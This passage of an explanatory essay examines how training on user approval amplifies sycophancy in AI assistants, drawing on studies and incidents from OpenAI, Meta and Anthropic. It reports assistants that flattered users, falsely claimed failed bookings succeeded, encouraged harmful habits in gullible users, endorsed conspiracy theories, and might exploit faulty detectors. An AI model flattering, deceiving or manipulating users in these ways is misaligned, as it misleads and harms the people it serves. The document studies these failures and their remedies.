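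$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training and $r(y)$ is its reward. The second sum is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this change is penalized, so a small $\beta$ lets training move the model further to increase reward.

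At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is only possible if $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant that is the same for all answers.

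The Arena's figures can illustrate the effect. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(28.4/19.8)$, or about 0.36. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by $e^{0.36/\beta}$. The table shows the result for two models, one that gave agreeable answers 30% of the time before training and one that gave them 1% of the time.

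| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Agreeable answers, starting from 30% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 47% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 72% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 94% | 27% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the starting shares are invented and the calculations assume that all agreeable answers earn one score and all other answers earn another, that the reward model reproduces the votes exactly, and that training reaches the best solution. The size of $\beta$ means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Since Arena users were often right, much of the extra agreement would be harmless.

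### When training makes agreement less common

Real answers of the same kind vary in quality, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when their rewards vary too. They consider only prompts in which the user holds a false belief, so any agreement is sycophantic. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its corrections. (They write the formula with $\beta$ upside down, so a large value in their paper means strong training.)

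Light training favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but under heavy training a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, so if the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, light training ($\beta = 2$) lowers that to 26%. Heavy training ($\beta = 0.5$) instead raises it to 71%, because the charming answers become much more common.

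Shapira and colleagues also show that agreement can win a majority of votes without earning a higher average reward. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is the average of the log-odds across pairs. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. They win 54% of the votes overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make the model agree less. The calculation that turns 59% into a gap of 0.36 doesn't account for this kind of variation between pairs.

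To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, the researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion or "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

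The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A model that had already gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

Shapira and colleagues stress that the reward was higher for agreement on a substantial share of prompts, but their figures also mean that it was higher for correction on most of them. This fits the finding by Yang, Zehr and colleagues that preference training raised sycophancy in only some of the models they followed. But the questions had known answers, whereas Arena voters' preference for agreement was strongest on moral and personal matters.

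Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favour agreement most strongly when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Arena votes and in-product feedback are both collected this way. The researchers didn't test the conjecture. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the same reasoning to bias caused by changes in the raters' state.

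The theory also suggests a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the simplified Arena example, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is 0.36, which equals the reward gap. This requires a detector that recognises false beliefs and endorsements of them, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

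### Simulated users who were easy to please

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so training can produce different behaviour toward different people if the conversation reveals what kind of person is asking. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model now long out of date, and with other language models playing the users.

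The researchers simulated four kinds of conversation, in which users confided in the assistant as if it were a therapist, asked it to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. The simulated users rated the answers, and the researchers trained the assistant on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, using a method that works with separate thumbs up and down and doesn't need pairs of answers. Then they collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process.

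Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had safety training and had behaved well in nearly all of these settings. The booking users couldn't see the tool fail and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted an error. After training, the assistant often claimed the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to encourage destructive habits in users who wanted support for them. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed similar problems.

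In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users gullible and likely to reward encouragement, while the rest were independent-minded and gave sensible ratings. Even when just 2% were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. The majority's sensible ratings didn't prevent this because they were for answers to people with recognisably different backgrounds. This also happened when the conversations didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

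Williams and colleagues tried the obvious safeguards, with mixed results. Adding safety data, including HH-RLHF, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the resulting assistant no longer lied about successful bookings but discouraged users from booking at all, which is harder to spot. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. For models trained with extra safety data, the scores sometimes improved while the harmful behaviour remained.

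All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that led them to reward harm. In the advice conversations, users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, a setup that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Their experiments show what training can do if some users reward bad answers, but they can't show how many users do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

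OpenAI updated GPT-4o for ChatGPT users in a rollout that ran from April 24 to 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including the extra reward signal from users' thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards them, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

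A calculation with invented numbers shows how adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.2 points lower than the candid one's. At 60%, it is 0.1 points higher. If a model initially flattered 30% of the time, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would result in 5% flattery in the first case and 54% in the second. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used, and its account didn't include a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

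OpenAI's usual pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But the measures OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings has an advantage on a test that counts them, so the A/B tests were a poor check on that part of the training.

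Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about changes in tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI followed the favourable reactions of users instead of the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation from November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's summary. In the copy that Khaleej Times published, four employees say that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but according to Slashdot's summary, the company overruled them because users kept returning.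 Even though returning the next day takes more commitment than clicking a thumbs-up, that measure also favoured the sycophantic version.

After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects and uses feedback, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to hold a model back if testers have doubts, even when its A/B results are good.

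When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of its daily users still used the model. They were no longer using the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so their attachment doesn't show that the update was good. But it does make it hard to dismiss all approval of GPT-4o's warmth as the product of a faulty metric.

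### Training on hearts in Meta's assistant

Meta ran the experiment that is missing from OpenAI's account. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of a Llama 3 model that differ only in how much training rewarded answers likely to earn a "love" reaction. This reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions were also trained with a helpfulness reward, weighted 0.7, from a model trained on expert annotators' choices, and a safety reward, weighted 0.3, from another model. Meta then randomly assigned real users to one of the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

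Meta had picked hearts as its signal partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may have given more hearts.

| | No love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
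|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest weight increased hearts by 28%, but that was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. A gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 1 to 19 extra hearts. Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, while one user can give many hearts.

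Meta describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. The gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions is more informative. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a gap of that size means annotators would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. That is close to the Arena's preference for agreeable answers, so it would be inconsistent to call one negligible and the other alarming.

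The clearest change was in tone. The trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. They said goodbye more often because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart in the training data. The model with the largest weight learned from this to end conversations early, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish.

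Users can't have wanted the assistant to cut their conversations short, so the hearts were misleading in this respect. It is harder to say whether the warmer tone was a fault. The warmer models scored lower by the annotators' standard, but the annotators weren't the people looking for companionship. In the live test, the developers counted hearts and didn't ask users whether their conversations had helped them. The paper also doesn't measure how often the models agreed with users who were wrong, so it offers little direct evidence on sycophancy.

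Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even justified ones. Meta tried to correct for this by filtering the training data, but that made little difference, and the company relied on the separate safety reward instead. Unsafe answers still became slightly more common in both trained versions. To address the farewells, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests rewarding an answer for being likely to get a heart only when it also scores well on helpfulness. Answers would then have to meet the written standard before users' approval counted.

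### Llama 4 and the Arena

Developers can also pursue votes by making several versions of a model and picking the one voters like best. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released for anyone to download.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Maverick. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In the battles, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, The Decoder reported. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd on the same leaderboard, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said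 it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena had no specific rule against testing customized models.

If Arena votes measured what users want, Meta released a worse assistant to the public than the experimental version. Otherwise, the score of 1417 was poor evidence of either version's quality. Meta hasn't said in these accounts whether it trained the experimental version on votes or only selected it because it did well in them.

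In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta models on the Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues object that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than one who tests a single model. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had submitted its own models to the Arena.

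Part of the advantage is luck. If 27 versions were equally good and their measured scores were typically off by 10 points, the highest score would be expected to be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants scored 1059 and 1097.

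LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit such noise by choosing the highest score. LMArena's stronger argument is that the boost from a lucky score shrinks as new votes come in after release. It estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. It also said that any developer could test several versions, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in.

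Fresh votes remove the luck from the chosen version's score, but developers have still picked the version that best suits the voters. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since it helps developers "identify their best models". Whether it does depends on what voters prefer, because a version that wins by using more emoticons will keep its lead however many new votes it gets. Willison complained that the Arena's first reply on social media didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the losing scores private.

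Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, using Arena data for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
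|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains don't carry over to tasks outside the Arena. A knowledge test is weak evidence for this, because a model could answer everyday requests much better without knowing more facts. LMArena objected that ArenaHard isn't the same as the Arena, since its prompts never change and a language model, here GPT-4o, picks the winners.

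The experiment also provides little evidence about training on approval, because the copies learned by imitating example answers and no reward model scored their own attempts. In addition, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A model could therefore do better on ArenaHard by training on the kinds of question that Arena users ask, even if it learned nothing from their votes.

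## Does approval in the moment match later judgement?

Defenders of preference data collected without guidelines can answer many objections by saying that users are entitled to their tastes, including a taste for flattery. That defence is weaker if the same users later decide their votes were wrong, as the meal-delivery entrepreneur might once the savings are gone. Both judgements follow the user's own standard, so a developer can't choose between them just by deferring to the user.

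### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study this problem in social media feeds. They compare a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. If the host assumes the guest enjoyed the chips and refills the bowl, this may leave the guest worse off, although refilling a salad bowl would be fine. In their model the platform wants to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users' behaviour.

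Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The platform shows items such as posts or videos one after another. After each item there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and $q$ is the probability after each item that it still wants more. For every item, the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

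On average, the user sees $1/(1-q)$ items they want. The impulsive self then keeps them there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, which are worth nothing to them. The average session length $T$ and the net value $S$ to the reflective self are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the platform. The table shows what happens as the content appeals more to the impulsive self, with $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$.

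| Chance that the impulsive self continues ($p$) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees only session length, which doubles as the user's net value falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ changes, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net value. This is because the platform can lengthen sessions by making the content harder to resist until net value reaches zero, after which the user abruptly quits.

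Better content can also lengthen sessions. If the impulsive self plays no part and better content raises $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session again lasts ten items, but its net value is 10 instead of 0. The platform can't use average session length to tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues show that behaviour is a good guide when no content strongly tempts the impulsive self and all of it is about equally valuable.

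A user has to act to give a thumbs-up, whereas a session can run long just because the user fails to stop. The model therefore applies to thumbs only if people give them out of a quick pleasure that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It can't be used to estimate how often that happens, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. In PRISM, what people said they valued was only weakly related to what they said drove their choices, which is consistent with a conflict between impulse and reflection but doesn't establish one.

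### What Claude's users approved of

The largest body of evidence on real assistants comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit their job. Claude could mislead them about whether they are suited to other work, or lead them to put a job title above the creative fulfilment they actually care about. It could also write a cover letter that misrepresents their motives, and they could send it unchanged.

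One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, confirming a delusion might count as severe and failing to challenge a misperception as moderate. Praise for the meal-delivery plan could therefore be rated moderate.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any of these three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

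To see whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than for all rated conversations, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. This held across subjects, so the difference isn't just due to people rating personal conversations more kindly than failed attempts at code.

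The thumbs-up share fell well below the baseline when a conversation contained signs that the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

That drop results partly from the method. The signs often included expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they regret taking Claude's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Users who sent a drafted message and were pleased with the result wouldn't count as harmed, and many others never came back to say what happened. The data show that ratings are low when people voice regret, but not how many people who act on such advice come to regret it.

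Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, and still gave a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some had apparently cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Most continued to believe it, so they had no reason to withdraw their approval.

### What the thumbs can't establish

Users choose whether to give a thumbs rating, so those who do may differ from other users. The mix of raters can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people may complain about basic failures, so emotionally charged conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

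One Claude model inferred the harms from single conversations with other Claude models. Opus 4.5's grade was within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A mild case graded as moderate counts as a match, even though the comparison of ratings included only moderate and severe cases.

The comparison is also only a correlation. Someone inclined to let Claude make their decisions may rate it generously whatever it answers. These users never saw an alternative reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves, so the data can't show which they would have preferred. Each thumbs rating also covers a whole conversation, and a user may have liked parts of it that had nothing to do with the distortion. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which a user could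 endorse on reflection.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would encourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had Opus 4.5 mark the disempowering ones. They then used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly rose or fell as the samples grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model favoured such answers, as the raters appeared to.

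This result is better than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but the reward model didn't discourage the behaviour either. The prompts were artificial, and the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers that seemed equivalent, which could have hidden a small effect. The test therefore supports adding a separate signal for effects on the user's autonomy, as Sharma and colleagues recommend, more than it supports the claim that existing reward models cause the problem.

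### Asking people after they know the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting users' later judgement directly, by asking for feedback once the consequences of an answer are known or at least simulated. When someone rates advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic.

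One experiment tested this with an assistant that advised shoppers. Each time, the assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it. If the assistant falsely said that one did, the customer would be pleased until they bought the television and found that it didn't.

The researchers trained small Llama models as assistants, using the preferences of a language model that played the customers and judged the answers. In the ordinary version, the simulated customer compared two conversations immediately after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the purchase met its requirement. Ordinary training made customers more satisfied, but their purchases served them less well, and the assistants learned to claim features that products lacked.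 Training with hindsight improved both customers' satisfaction and how well their purchases served them.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the service immediately after their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

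| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Benefit was −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product, 0 if they bought nothing, and, if they bought a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so an A/B test that used only those ratings would have given the company no reason to prefer the honest one.

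Simulated outcomes will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, as long as the simulator doesn't see what the assistant told the user, because the assistant then can't improve the forecast by sounding confident and gains nothing from misleading people. But the simulator can still make the same mistakes as the assistant. If it also left out cancellations, the meal-delivery business would succeed in the simulation and the flattering answer would keep its high score.

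In the shopping task, the assistant's advice was unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because each customer had one stated requirement and a table of features showed whether a product met it. Few requests for personal advice have such a clear result, and Liang and colleagues say that more complicated situations will need simulations that adapt as events unfold. Participants were also shopping to the researchers' specifications, not for something they wanted. The study shows that people can be as satisfied with a misleading assistant as with an honest one. Because language models supplied all the training feedback, it does not show that training on real people's immediate ratings would have produced the misleading one.

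### Waiting for real outcomes

Delayed surveys use real outcomes instead of simulated ones. They are most useful for comparing whole assistants. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained use, one led by Luettgau and one by Kirk, that found no discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. If people had rated the individual conversations highly, those ratings would have given a different impression.

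Surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than ordinary use, according to Kleinberg and colleagues. To detect a rise from 50% to 53% in the share of users who are still glad of an assistant's advice a month later, a company would need about 4,300 replies for each version of the assistant, by the usual statistical standards. If one user in 20 replied, it would have to invite about 87,000 people per version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this before a major release, but it couldn't survey enough people to label every answer used in training.

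It is also hard to tell which answer helped or hurt. The entrepreneur may have had fifty conversations with the assistant, talked to an accountant and lost a supplier before the survey arrives. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. As the wait grows, feedback becomes sparser and noisier, and training goes back to relying on whatever signal is plentiful.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check plentiful signals such as session length, not to replace them. A platform can rely more on session length if changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, and should rely on it less if satisfaction falls. It can also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the table's fourth row, users would report wanting five items and getting ten. The same check could work for thumbs. A developer could survey a small sample of users to learn on which subjects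 a thumbs-up still predicts approval a month later.

OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure this. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. According to The Decoder, the company's real test is whether people return and feel they are making progress.

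At least in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, whether people return is a better measure than how long they stay, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But it is still crude, since users in the first three rows of the table would all come back even though the value of their visits ranges from 5 to 2. The model also assumes that people correctly foresee how a visit will go. Someone who wrongly believes that an assistant is helping them will return, and will also report progress.

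The Decoder also reported that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break reminder as an item with little pull and little value, which should help mainly when the other content is hard to resist. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value, no pull, and never satisfies the reflective self. With $p = 0.8$ and the table's other numbers, the reminders raise the user's net value from 1 to about 1.9 and shorten the average session from 9 items to about 8. With $p = 0$, they lower the net value from 5 to about 4.4. A company that judged the reminders by session length alone would reject them even when $p = 0.8$, where they help the user.

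### When the assistant shapes the second thoughts

An assistant can influence later approval too, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than approval in the moment. The Claude users who had come to believe in a conspiracy would probably have praised the assistant in a survey a month later. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who discussed a conflict with an affirming chatbot became more convinced that they were right, which could make them less likely to see its advice as a mistake. Training on delayed approval might even reward an assistant for changing users' beliefs so thoroughly that they never have regrets.

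Luck also affects how users judge an answer in hindsight. If the meal-delivery business survives because a competitor closes, the entrepreneur may remember the flattering answer as wise. If it fails for an unrelated reason, they may blame an answer that was sound. Simulation can reduce this problem because a developer can average the results of many possible futures instead of relying on the one each user experienced.

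Liang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a later judgement is worth having when the user has learned something that the assistant didn't tell them and couldn't alter. Participants gave both ratings in the same session, so they had hardly any time to reflect, but the misleading assistant's average still fell by more than a point because buyers had learned something of this kind. The entrepreneur's bank balance would provide similar evidence. A user who believes they are being secretly persecuted may never get such evidence, especially if they treat every new event as further proof.

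This counts against Sharma and colleagues' own suggestion that assistants could periodically ask users how things are going. The way an assistant asks whether its advice helped can influence the answer, and the user may have relied on the assistant to interpret what happened in the meantime. Someone else could ask instead, after giving the user relevant information from another source.

For many personal decisions, people can't find out how the alternative would have gone. Someone who ended a relationship on an assistant's advice may be content because the advice was good, or because they have since adopted the assistant's description of their former partner as "toxic". A survey would record the same approval in both cases, however long the researchers waited.
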